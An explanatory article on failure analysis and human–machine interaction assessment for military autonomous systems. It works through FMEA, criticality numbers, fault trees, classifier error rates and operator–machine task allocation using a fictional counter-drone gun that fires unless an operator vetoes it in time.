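# Failure analysis and human–machine interaction assessment in the development of military autonomous systems

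## What is analysed, and at which stages of development

Armed forces own machines that steer themselves, recognise objects and, in some cases, fire weapons. Failure analysis identifies how such a machine could go wrong, preferably before a failure occurs. Human–machine interaction assessment examines what operators see, how long they have to act, and how they and the machine could mislead each other. Analysts begin both at the concept stage and continue until the system leaves service. They produce a set of rules for what the system must do and must never do, with evidence that it complies.

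### Autonomy, and who can stop it

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out some of its actions without a person ordering each one. A supply boat that steers itself around obstacles is autonomous only in navigation. Software that marks vehicles in a video feed and ranks them for an analyst is autonomous in target recognition, though it neither moves nor carries a weapon. Most public argument is about weapons that pick a target and fire. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that a definition covering only what happens from launch onward can miss failures in the advice and planning software used beforehand.

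Whether a system uses artificial intelligence is a separate question. Some autonomous weapons use none, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and a remotely operated drone may leave every targeting decision to its pilot. States have argued about binding rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their review conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended with an agreement to continue work for another two years.

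The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not cover unarmed platforms, but failure analysts have no reason to exclude them. An unarmed boat with a bad map can ram a friendly ship, and recognition software that mislabels an object can lead to a shot at the wrong target.

Engineers usually classify human control by the person's position relative to a control loop. With a person in the loop, the machine may find, track and rank targets, but a person starts each action. With a person on the loop, the machine starts actions by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time.

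US terms do not match these exactly. The Department of Defense calls the first arrangement "semi-autonomous" and the second "operator-supervised", while its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covers both the second and the third. The border between the first two depends on what counts as choosing a target. An operator who selects a particular flight of enemy aircraft has chosen a target, but one who sets the weapon to attack a certain model of aircraft has not, because under the directive a type is not a "specific target group". People often confuse these labels, and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the confusion can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

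Practice may be moving from the first arrangement towards the second. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text describes future systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

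A person on the loop is useful only if they can intervene. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence laboratory Dstl, Boardman and McNeish list the ways in which live supervision fails. Jamming or weather can cut the link. One person may have too many machines to watch, or more information than anyone can process. Point defence, the close protection of one site or ship, may be too fast for live supervision. In these cases, people have to exercise control beforehand by limiting where, when and against what the system may act. The outcome to avoid is what diplomats have started to call nominal human control, where the operator is there mainly to satisfy a policy and has neither the time nor the understanding to change anything.

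### The example: a gun against small drones

The worked example from here on is a fictional gun system that defends a base against small drones. All its figures are illustrative.

A radar detects drones at 3 km. They fly at 50 m/s, so they arrive in 60 s. A classifier, software that labels each radar track as a drone or something else, takes the first 8 s, and the gun needs the last 20 s to aim and fire. That leaves 32 s for the one operator, who can veto any engagement. If the operator does nothing, the gun fires. In the first version of the design, a veto counts only if it arrives before the 20 s firing sequence starts. Friendly helicopters share the airspace, and 50 m/s is also an ordinary speed for a helicopter, so the classifier cannot distinguish them from drones by speed alone.

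The operator's time follows from the detection range *R* and the speed *v*:

operator's time = *R*/*v* − 28 s

The classifier's 8 s and the gun's 20 s add up to 28 s regardless of the drone's speed. At 75 m/s the whole flight lasts 40 s, which leaves the operator 12 s. At 100 m/s the operator has 2 s. The gun, the screen and the veto button are the same in all three cases, yet an operator who supervises the gun at 50 m/s cannot usefully do so at 100 m/s. The form of human control therefore depends on both the machine and its surroundings, and cannot be determined from a label in a brochure. Formally, the gun is an operator-supervised system for the static defence of a base, a use that the Department of Defense exempts from its senior review.

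### A loss with nothing broken

The rest of the analysis uses five terms. A loss is an outcome everyone wants to avoid, such as a death or the destruction of a friendly aircraft. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad enough conditions, such as the gun tracking a friendly helicopter as a target. A failure mode is a specific way a component, a function or an exchange between operator and machine can go wrong. For example, the radar drops a track, the classifier mislabels one, or the veto comes too late. The operating conditions are the places, weather, traffic, targets and communications for which the team designs the system; much of the literature calls them the operational design domain. A safety constraint is a testable statement of what the system must do, or must never do, to prevent a hazard or keep it from becoming a loss. One candidate is that the gun must never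 start the firing sequence on a track that has been on the operator's screen for less than 20 s.

Losses can start without anything breaking. Suppose a friendly helicopter is returning at 50 m/s, flying low behind a ridge. Its crew has switched off the transponder that would identify it, as local procedure requires. The radar detects the helicopter as it clears the ridge 2 km away, which leaves 40 s of flight. The classifier takes 8 s and labels it a drone. Seen low and nose-on, the helicopter resembles few of the helicopters in the training data, and the specification allows a small share of such errors.

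The operator has doubts and calls up the camera. The camera takes 10 s to swing round and focus, as its data sheet states, and the operator takes another 5 s to recognise the aircraft. At this range the operator had only 12 s, so the veto reaches the gun 3 s after it started its firing sequence.

The radar, classifier, camera and gun all performed within their specifications, and the operator acted sensibly. The failure came from an assumption, because the 32 s figure held for detection at 3 km and nobody had included the ridge in the operating conditions. Air defences have caused friendly fire before, as in the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, so the example is less far-fetched than it may look.

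Official definitions of failure cover more than broken parts. The Department of Defense defines failure as any inability of a system to perform as intended, and lists causes that include coding errors, jamming, faulty human–machine interaction and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It calls the result an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. UNIDIR reserves "accident" for failures that involve unintended harm to people. However, analysts may adopt a broad definition of failure in their glossary and still list only broken parts in their analysis.

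UNIDIR goes further and calls accidents inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between one item and the next. The helicopter case is tightly coupled because every second the radar loses leaves the operator with one second less. But the evidence for inevitability comes from reactors, space shuttles and an oil rig, and applies to weapons only by analogy. The analogy is a good reason to look for accidents in which no part breaks, but it is little help in estimating how often they will happen.

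The candidate constraint above would have saved the helicopter, which had been on the screen for only 12 s when the gun started its sequence. It would also have stopped the gun from firing at any drone that first appears closer than 2.4 km, the distance a drone flying at 50 m/s covers in 48 s (8 + 20 + 20 s). Nearly every safety constraint on a weapon involves this trade-off between preventing unintended engagements and missing real targets. The Department of Defense states explicitly that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, rather than never engaging targets.

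### From concept to disposal

A system passes through concept, requirements, design, build, test, approval, service, modification and disposal. Real programmes return to earlier stages, and Boardman and McNeish describe a continuous cycle rather than a sequence. The order still matters because developers learn more about the system as it moves through these stages but have less freedom to change it.

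At the concept stage, the team knows the threat and the site but little else, and cannot predict how accurate the classifier will be. But no decisions are fixed yet, so the base could still route its helicopters through a corridor where the gun cannot point, plan for a second operator, or buy jammers instead of a gun.

Requirements turn the idea into figures that a supplier must meet. Boardman and McNeish report sample requirements from a NATO research group, with blanks for each project to fill in. One requires the system to give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Whoever enters 32 s for the gun should also record the assumptions behind that figure: detection at 3 km, drones no faster than 50 m/s, and no ridge. Once the figures are in a contract, changing them requires negotiation.

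During design, the team divides the work between operator and machine, lays out the screen and decides what the system does if no one responds. Boardman and McNeish regard design and development as the stage with potentially the greatest effect on human involvement. The parts and the exchanges between them are now on paper, so analysts can examine them one by one, and moving a task from machine to operator still requires only a new drawing.

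At the build stage, learned functions differ from conventionally engineered ones because their behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer. Before training, analysts can list the kinds of mistake a classifier might make and choose data to prevent them. They can find the mistakes a particular classifier does make, such as taking a helicopter seen nose-on for a drone, only after it has been trained. They can then retrain it, but by that point the radar and gun mount have been built and are hard to change.

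Testing provides the first measurements of how long real operators take at a real console. Thresholds, screen layouts and training courses can still change at this stage, but a radar with too little range is much harder to fix. At approval, an authority accepts the remaining risk for a stated use, refuses it, or attaches limits, such as use only in daylight.

The gun's performance with the base's actual traffic and against an enemy who adapts becomes clear only in service. The unit can then change its procedures and restrict when and where the gun operates and what it may do, but changing the hardware may leave the base temporarily undefended. Boardman and McNeish ask for a way for crews to report odd behaviour or loss of control, and they want feedback above all just after a system enters service, after a model is retrained and after a move to new surroundings. When the system is modified,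 the affected parts of the analysis return to an earlier stage. A retrained classifier is treated as a new component when its failures are listed, even if every part number stays the same. Disposal involves making live ammunition safe and protecting recorded data, and it is the last chance to pass the failure record to whoever builds the successor.

Some programmes now have less time for this analysis. A US memorandum of 28 September 2026 orders faster approvals for anti-drone systems, including interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November. Under the memorandum, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material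 change creates new risk. This rule is reasonable if somebody can recognise a material change, which requires a written record of the original assumptions. If nobody recorded that the 32 s depend on open ground, moving the gun to a base with a ridge looks like the same use.

### The case for starting early

Engineers call moving testing and analysis to earlier stages of development a "left shift", because time runs from left to right on a project chart. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, argue that the shift has to include failures of AI and of its interactions with operators. They write that teams that do not understand those failures find the risks late and lose time and money. They give no cost figures, and their worked example, an imaginary air traffic control assistant, illustrates the method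 but cannot show that it saves time or money.

Figures for costs and savings do exist in a neighbouring field, human factors integration, which means designing systems around the abilities and limits of the people who will use them. In *Human factors integration in complex systems*, Almazrouei, Camelia and colleagues collect the best-known examples from earlier reviews. The US military spent $75 million on such work for the Comanche helicopter and claimed $3.29 billion in avoided costs, a return of 44 to 1. Design improvements to the Apache Longbow helicopter cost $12 million and saved $269 million, or 22 to 1. For the Fox reconnaissance vehicle, the estimated return was 33 to 1. In a 2009 handbook, the US Air Force put the cost of the work at 2 to 4.2% of acquisition cost and the possible return at up to 40 to 60 times the outlay.

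These ratios deserve less trust than they usually get. An avoided cost is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and the Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, before it entered service, so at least part of that $3.29 billion presumably concerns aircraft that were never built. The cases were published as examples of best practice, which makes them a poor sample. Almazrouei and colleagues themselves caution that the US programmes had unusually mature methods, and that human factors work was one part of a broader engineering effort. They found no precise figure for any missile system. All three vehicles carried crews, and the gun's central problem, that it starts engagements itself, does not arise in the same form with them.

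A more basic gap is that the ratios compare doing the work with not doing it, but the argument for a left shift requires comparing early work with late work. For that comparison, Almazrouei and colleagues offer only the 1:10:100 rule, under which a usability problem costs ten times as much to fix after development as during design, and a hundred times as much in operation. This is a rule of thumb, and its figures should not be used in budgets.

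The best support for starting early is the record of projects that began with a wrong assumption about people. The designers of the US Army's Stinger missile assumed that operators would perform perfectly, and Almazrouei and colleagues recount that the system delivered half its expected performance. The ridge is also easier to deal with the earlier a team notices it. At the concept stage the team can move the radar on a map, but by the trials it needs a mast or a new rule that lets some drones through. If the problem goes unnoticed until the system is in service, it may be discovered only when it endangers the helicopter.

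Early analysis relies on guesses, some of which will be wrong, and it cannot examine a classifier that nobody has trained. Larwood and colleagues concede that how to check whether a team has defined the operating conditions correctly is still an open research question. An early analysis that nobody repeats may even do harm, because readers may mistake its old guesses for findings. Companies also resist paying for early analysis. Almazrouei and colleagues interviewed twelve people at a developer of missiles and guided weapons and heard of little formal training, few human factors requirements in project specifications and patchy contact with end users, usually because of cost and schedule. Interviews at one firm do not show what is typical of the industry, though people have long complained that this work comes too late.

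### Which method, and when

Analysts combine several methods because no single method finds every kind of failure. For example, a list of broken parts would never have revealed the helicopter case, nor would a study of the operator's screen reveal a cracked gun mount. The stages below are those at which each method is mainly used, though a modification can reopen any of them.

| Question | Method | Main stages |
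|---|---|---|
| How can each part or function fail, and how serious is it? | Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a part-by-part table | Design; build, once a learned function exists |
| Which combinations of failures would cause one unwanted event? | Fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the event | Design |
| Where can operator and machine mislead each other? | Paired decision-loop diagram (OODA²), a drawing of both decision cycles and every exchange between them | Concept, design |
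| Which commands would be unsafe in some context, even with nothing broken? | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control | Concept, requirements, design |
| How often will the operator err, or run out of time? | Task timing and estimates of human error | Design, test |
| Which risks come first, and what must the system never do? | Risk ranking and safety constraints | Requirements, design |
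| Do the constraints hold with real people and real faults? | Trials with operators and deliberate faults | Test |
| Is the system safe enough for this use? | Safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence | Drafted from requirements on; decided at approval |
| What did the analysis miss? | Incident and accident analysis | Service |

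## Listing how components and learned functions fail

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which uses a table to list how each part can fail and the effects of each failure, was one of the first systematic methods of failure analysis. The US military published the first procedure in 1949. NASA used the method in the Apollo programme and car makers later adopted it, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance page *FMEA/FMECA*.

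### Filling in the table

The classic military version is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), usually called MIL-STD-1629A. The standard was withdrawn in August 1998, according to Standards.ie's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980), but military and space programmes still use it widely.

A team first defines what the system has to do in each phase of a mission, in what surroundings, and what counts as a failure. It then draws block diagrams showing the parts and functions and how they depend on one another. For the gun, the blocks would include the radar, the classifier, the operator's screen, the veto button, the camera, the gun mount and a recorder that stores the data from each engagement.

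Next, the analysts ask how each block could fail, using a checklist from the Department of Defense. An item may operate too early, fail to operate when it should, operate intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output, or deliver degraded output. For example, the gun's firing circuit could make the gun fire before the operator's time is up, prevent it from firing at all, or keep it firing after the drone has come down.

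For each failure mode, the analysts list the likely causes and trace the effects on the item, its assembly and the whole system. They note how the operator would detect the failure and what would compensate for it, such as a backup part or an action by the operator. They also consider what happens if the operator reacts wrongly to an abnormal reading. Then they grade the failure by its worst potential consequence and propose a design change. The team either makes the change or records why it did not, and repeats the analysis for every changed part of the design. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) sets out the car industry's current seven-step version, which has the same core and ends with a formal report.

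Analysts assess each failure as if it were the only one in the system. But if a failure would go unnoticed, the Department of Defense requires them to add a second failure and determine whether the two together could be catastrophic.

Three rows for the gun might look like this, with illustrative scores from 1 to 10. A high detection score means people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three scores.

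| Item | Failure mode and cause | Effect on the item | Effect on the system | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labels a friendly helicopter as a drone; training data contain few helicopters seen nose-on | Wrong label on the screen | Gun fires at the helicopter unless the operator vetoes in time | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 | Add such helicopters to the training data and retrain |
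| Veto button | Sends no signal when pressed; corroded contact | No veto reaches the gun | Gun fires despite the veto | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 | Test the button at the start of every shift |
| Engagement recorder | Stops recording; full disk | No data stored | Unit cannot review the engagement | 5 | 7 | 6 | 210 | Add a warning light |

A failed veto button harms nobody by itself, and nobody notices the failure until someone needs the button. It becomes deadly when the classifier also mislabels a helicopter, so the exception for hidden failures matters. Testing the button every shift might lower its detection score from 9 to 3 and its RPN from 180 to 60, but its severity would stay at 10. *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model* (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) explains that analysts score severity on the assumption that the failure happens,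 so design changes rarely reduce it.

Teams that merge tables should check which way each scale runs. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a study of safety methods for machine learning, uses the reverse of the scale above, with 10 for the failures people are most likely to detect.

### The functional version and the criticality version

Analysts can list functions instead of parts before anyone has chosen a radar or a button. For example, one function of a gun system is to carry the operator's veto to the gun. The veto may never arrive, arrive late, or stop the wrong engagement, whether it travels by cable or by radio. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that a functional analysis can cover every aspect of a system, while a part-by-part analysis covers only hardware. The functional analysis is less detailed, but the Department of Defense considers a rough analysis done in time to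 influence the design more valuable than a detailed one done too late.

Military programmes often add a criticality analysis, which turns FMEA into FMECA. It ranks each failure mode by severity and probability together. The Department of Defense uses four severity categories, from I (death or loss of the weapon system) to IV (unscheduled repair). Without failure data, analysts assign one of five probability levels, from frequent to extremely unlikely, and plot the failure modes on a grid of severity against probability. With data, they calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

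*C* = *β* × *α* × *λ* × *t*

Here *λ* is the part's failure rate, *α* the share of its failures that take this form, *β* the probability that such a failure causes the loss in question, and *t* the operating time. Suppose the veto button fails 20 times per million hours, 30% of these failures are silent, and the gun is on for 720 hours a month. The analyst sets *β* to 0.1, the top of the range that the department suggests for a "possible loss". Then *C* = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.00002 × 720, or about 0.0004 deadly failures a month. The button's criticality is the sum of *C* over all its failure modes of the same severity.

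The result looks more exact than it is. A colleague who sets *β* at 0.01 gets a result one tenth as large, and no handbook can settle which value is right. The department advises using criticality numbers only to indicate relative priority, because they rest on subjective judgement.

### The trouble with the risk priority number

The classifier and the recorder both score 210 (10 × 3 × 7 and 5 × 7 × 6), although only the classifier's failure can kill. Twelve combinations of scores give 210, with severities ranging from 3 to 10. The veto button, whose failure can also kill, scores only 180. A team that acted on everything above 200 would repair the recorder but not the button.

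The scores are ranks, and a severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 5, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. Perreault and colleagues point out that the RPN looks like a mathematical quantity but only puts the rows in order, so the gap between two RPNs does not measure a difference in importance. The tie at 210 is a reason to doubt the order as well.

Practitioners noticed this long ago. Quality Digest (2020) gives a similar pair of failures, both with an RPN of 240, and notes that the older rules already required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the RPN. In 2019 the US and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN with an action priority. The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority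 Number* explains that the team must find an action or improve its controls at high priority, and should do so at medium priority. Under this system, the classifier and the veto button would both rank above the recorder. SAE International (2021), the engineering standards body, has since added action priority to its own FMEA standard, along with a supplement for systems that monitor themselves and respond to faults.

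Action priority improves the ranking but not the scores that go into it. An analyst still has to decide that the classifier should get a 3 for occurrence, and for a learned function, occurrence is the hardest score in the row to estimate.

### What changes for a learned function

The veto button fails because a contact corrodes, and replacing the button fixes it. The classifier has no parts that wear out. It gives the same wrong label whenever it receives the same input, and so would an identical spare. A failure rate per hour, the *λ* in the criticality formula, therefore means little for the classifier. The Department of Defense excluded software from its 1980 procedure.

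*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), a paper on neural networks in highly automated driving, explains such errors as a weakness in the network combined with data that trigger it. Its examples of errors all have counterparts at the gun:

- In a false positive, the classifier labels a helicopter as a drone.
- In a false negative, it labels a drone as a bird.
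- With an unreliable confidence estimate, the screen presents a guess as a near-certainty.
- If the label takes 15 s instead of 8 s, the operator loses 7 s.
- If the position is wrong, the camera swings towards empty sky.

A classifier error does not always make the whole system fail, because the operator may still stop the gun. But the operator may get no warning. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) lists an "out-of-distribution sample", an input unlike the training data, as a failure mode. With such an input, the software runs without a fault, but its output is probably wrong.

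Errors that depend on the input also come in clusters. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless tracks, or about 20 out of 990. Forty of the 990 are helicopters flying low and nose-on, and the classifier gets 12 of those wrong. Its error rate is 30% on those helicopters and about 0.8% on the other 950 tracks. A crew that flies home that way every evening faces the 30% rate, so the analysts should split the row by operating conditions and score each part separately.

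Backups are also less useful when failures cluster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A second copy of the gun's classifier would presumably mislabel the same helicopter.

Pan and colleagues keep the FMEA table but change its entries. One of their failure modes is drift, where the data in use come to differ from the training data. Drift can be caused by new sensors, among other things, and detected by a rising error on a fixed set of test cases. The remedy is monitoring and re-evaluation. Another failure mode is overconfidence, which shows up as errors made with high confidence. One remedy is to let the system abstain and pass the case to a person. For the gun, abstaining would mean holding fire on doubtful tracks, which would protect helicopters but let more drones through.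 The proposal is sensible, but the paper's three case studies illustrate reliability methods and do not compare the number of failures found with and without the new table.

The causes column has the most entries. In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) use a list of 31 root causes for failures of machine learning in weapons, from mislabelled training data to deception by an enemy. They cross these with at least 15 functions of a weapon, from transport to detonation, and arrive at 465 combinations to assess. Many of the combinations must be empty, since few weapons need a learned function in storage, but a team that works through the list will still have far more rows than it would for a radar.

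Many of these causes cannot be found just by watching the finished system fail. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* that they can lie in data collection, training or the structure of the model. One response is to analyse the training process as well as the product. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) does this with guide words, which are short prompts that help analysts think of deviations. "Perturbed", for instance, prompts them to consider an outside attacker. The method applies guide words to each stage of development and then to the layers inside the network.

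Another response is to add a second program that monitors the first. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a monitor that detects when an object detector has missed something critical to safety. The paper describes the monitor as an addition to a robust detector, not a replacement for one, because the monitor can also raise false alarms and miss failures. If the gun had such a monitor, the FMEA would need rows for the monitor's failure modes.

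### How many alarms are right

Even when a classifier catches 95% of drones and wrongly flags only 2% of everything else, how often its alarms are right depends on what proportion of the objects it classifies are drones.

Out of 1,000 tracks, suppose 10 are hostile drones. The classifier catches 95% of them, which makes 9.5 true alarms on average. It also flags 2% of the 990 harmless tracks, which makes 19.8 false alarms. Of 29.3 alarms, 9.5 are right, or about a third. In general, if *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile tracks caught and *f* the share of harmless tracks flagged:

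share of alarms that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |

The classifier is the same in all three rows, but most of its alarms are right during a mass attack and almost all are wrong in a quiet month. This gun fires if nobody acts, so the operator must veto every false alarm. At 10 hostile tracks per 1,000, the operator's main job is therefore stopping the gun. To make 90% of alarms right at that rate, the developers would have to cut the share of harmless tracks that the classifier flags from 2% to about 0.1%.

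To score the classifier's row, the analysts therefore need a count of the traffic at the base as well as the supplier's accuracy figures. They need a new count when the gun moves to another site.

### Working backwards with a fault tree

An FMEA works forward from each failure to its effects. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that even the version that adds criticality analysis provides no model for calculating whole-system reliability, and that estimating the probability of an event usually requires a fault tree.

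For the gun, the event at the top is "the gun fires at a harmless track". Two things have to happen together: the classifier falsely identifies the track as a drone, and the veto fails to stop the gun. The analyst draws both below the top event and connects them to it through an AND gate, a symbol meaning that the event above occurs only if all the events below it do. If a false identification has a probability of 0.02 and a missed veto a probability of 0.1, and the two are independent, the analyst multiplies them:

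0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

If the gun fired at one in every 500 harmless tracks, and 990 of every 1,000 tracks were harmless, it would fire at about two harmless tracks per 1,000. These may be birds or helicopters.

Below "missed veto" the analyst can draw an OR gate, which means that either a late operator or a failed button is enough to cause one. If the operator is too late one time in ten and the button fails one press in a thousand, button failures add almost nothing to the total probability of a missed veto. Button failure had a severity of 10 in the FMEA, which justified testing the button at every shift. The fault tree also shows that giving the operator more time would prevent many more unintended engagements than improving the button.

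The result assumes that the failures are independent. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence, and a ridge that both confuses the classifier and leaves the operator less time is evidence that the failures are linked. A fault tree also covers only the event at its top, so a gun's failure to stop a drone needs a separate tree, with an overcautious operator as one of the causes.

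### Seventy years of complaints

People who use FMEA have had mostly the same complaints for decades. Perreault and colleagues describe a 1991 case study of an approach radar that compared FMEAs from nine suppliers and found seven kinds of deficiency, including missing causes, careless severity grades and late delivery. Every supplier had some of them and at least one had all seven, although the contracts required MIL-STD-1629A, which warns against each. Reviews in 2009 and 2013 found largely the same problems. A 2017 survey of 220 papers and 109 patents recorded complaints about time, cost, lateness and results that depend on who does the work. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that the part-by-part version can be boring and repetitive, and that analysts end up documenting many failures of no consequence.

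Perreault and colleagues blame timing. Contracts may ask for an FMEA early in the design, before all the information for it is available. At the requirements stage, the team knows what the system must do. It learns the physical causes of failure only in detailed design, and can rescore a row only after the first tests. For a learned function, the team has to wait until after training. Perreault and colleagues suggest concentrating on the new parts of a design and accepting an incomplete table at first. They infer the timing explanation from standards and earlier papers, and say the adapted method needs further research.

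These complaints show that requiring the standard in a contract does not guarantee a good analysis, so whoever receives a finished table should ask where the scores came from. However, none of the complaints measures how many failures an FMEA finds or misses.

### What the method misses

The more fundamental criticism concerns software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees come from hardware engineering and assume random failures with measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they originate in the design and can be removed only by changing it. Khlaaf writes that counting random failures will not uncover such causes, and that examining parts one by one misses failures that arise from the behaviour of the whole system. She concludes that these techniques do not suit AI-based systems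 and recommends broader methods that start from hazards.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a paper on the car industry's safety standard, accepts that machine learning has faults of its own, such as a flawed training set. But it argues that these faults all lead to the same failure mode, an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures also take that form, so existing methods of failure analysis should apply.

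An FMEA can correctly list "wrong label for some input" as a failure mode, but the entry is of little use to an analyst because it would be the same for every classifier. The analyst needs to know which inputs are mislabelled, under which conditions and how often. FMEA has no procedure for discovering this, so it has to come from data and tests. Khlaaf's most convincing argument is that a failure rate per hour is close to meaningless for a classifier. Her objection to the table itself is weaker, since it remains a good place to record known mistakes, their consequences and who is dealing with them. She also accepts FMEA as part of a wider assessment, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

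The other well-known gaps in FMEA are human error and combinations of failures. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that most accidents involve a significant human or external influence, which is not usually a failure mode in an FMEA. The rule on hidden failures, the entries on operator actions and the functional version of FMEA help if the team uses them, but long chains of causes remain difficult. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) attributes the coarse results of one FMEA-based diagnosis method to FMEA's focus on wide coverage rather than long causal chains.

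The case of the helicopter behind the ridge is one such chain. In a functional FMEA, analysts would probably list "veto arrives late" as a failure, with a slow operator or a faulty link as the cause. To add the late detection and the slow camera, they would have to trace the exchange between operator and machine second by second, which the table doesn't require. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts try to fill this gap by looking for unsafe commands instead of failed parts.

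## Dividing work between operator and machine, and finding where their exchanges fail

In the helicopter case, delays added up as information passed between the radar, the classifier, the operator and the camera, so the veto came too late. Analysts can find such a sequence on paper before anyone builds the gun. They first have to assign each job to the person or the machine, and then record everything that has to pass between the two.

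### Who does what

Engineers call this division of jobs function allocation. It usually follows a task analysis, which breaks a mission into pieces small enough to assign. *Task Analysis*, a paper on modelling people as part of a system, describes three levels of analysis. At the mission level, analysts work out what the system requires of human performance. At the function level, they assign each function to the operator or the system. At the task level, they list the actions, the information each action needs, and the figures needed to estimate workload and error later. For the gun, the mission is to stop drones without hitting anything else, one function is to identify a track, and one task is to call up the camera and recognise what it shows.

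Michael Miller, in *Human Representation Taxonomy for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, lists what a Department of Defense instruction requires of programme managers, including task analyses and an analysis of human error. He warns that with digital modelling, engineers make design decisions earlier, and if they leave people out of their models, they may make those decisions without seeing how operators affect the result.

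For a long time, designers assigned functions using lists of what people and machines each do better. The best known dates from 1951, when a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts compared the two for air traffic control. The group found people better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at repetitive work and tasks that need speed or force. By that list, the operator would identify the drone and the machine would aim the gun.

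The entries in such lists go out of date. In 1951 recognising patterns was a job for people, but the classifier now does it. The lists also describe ability in general, while the right division depends on the situation. The 15 s camera check fits into the operator's time at 50 m/s but not at 75 m/s, although the abilities of operator and machine are unchanged. And because the lists compare abilities one by one, they leave out the work that the division itself creates, such as checking the classifier's identification of tracks.

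Boardman and McNeish recommend regular reviews of the allocation during development, so that the risk assessment covers the loss of human involvement itself. They describe human control in six dimensions, which a NATO team drew up. For the gun's operator they work out as follows:

- Freedom of choice: the operator can veto or do nothing, and has no other option.
- Ability to change what the machine does: the veto works only until the firing sequence starts.
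- Time to decide and act: 32 s in the design case.
- Understanding of the situation: a radar track and, 10 s after the operator asks for it, a camera picture.
- Understanding of the system: this depends on whether the screen indicates how sure the classifier is.
- Ability to predict the system's behaviour: this depends on whether the operator knows that the classifier often mistakes helicopters seen nose-on.

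All six are matters of degree, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, an operator who understands the situation very well but has only 2 s to act has very little control.

Boardman and McNeish also consider the idea of a person in or on the loop too simple, because many people besides the operator influence what the machine does. A diagram that the UK submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons marks points of human control from a weapon's development through to its use. In the helicopter case, whoever chose the radar site influenced the outcome more than the operator did.

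### Patterns tried on uncrewed vessels

Designers can reuse team design patterns, which are templates that describe how people and machines share roles and responsibilities. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents three such patterns, developed at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, for naval operators who supervise uncrewed boats. The work started from a NASA scale with eight levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a machine that receives a mission and accepts no further instructions. The paper names each level and states whether the person is in, on or out of the loop.

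One pattern used level 4 throughout, "task delegation", in which the machine proposes ranked tasks and the operator selects one. Another used level 6, "goal delegation". Here the operator sets goals, the machine carries out the option it ranks highest, and the operator can intervene only after the machine has begun. The team built a screen for each pattern and had two naval experts try them in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. The experts had no clear favourite because each level had strengths in different situations.

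The team then combined the two levels. The machine gathers and interprets the sensor data at level 6, though the operator can always call up the unfiltered data. It ranks possible actions and gives reasons, and the operator can overrule the ranking. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, but safety-critical actions need the operator's approval. Before a mission, planners can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic execution at sea.

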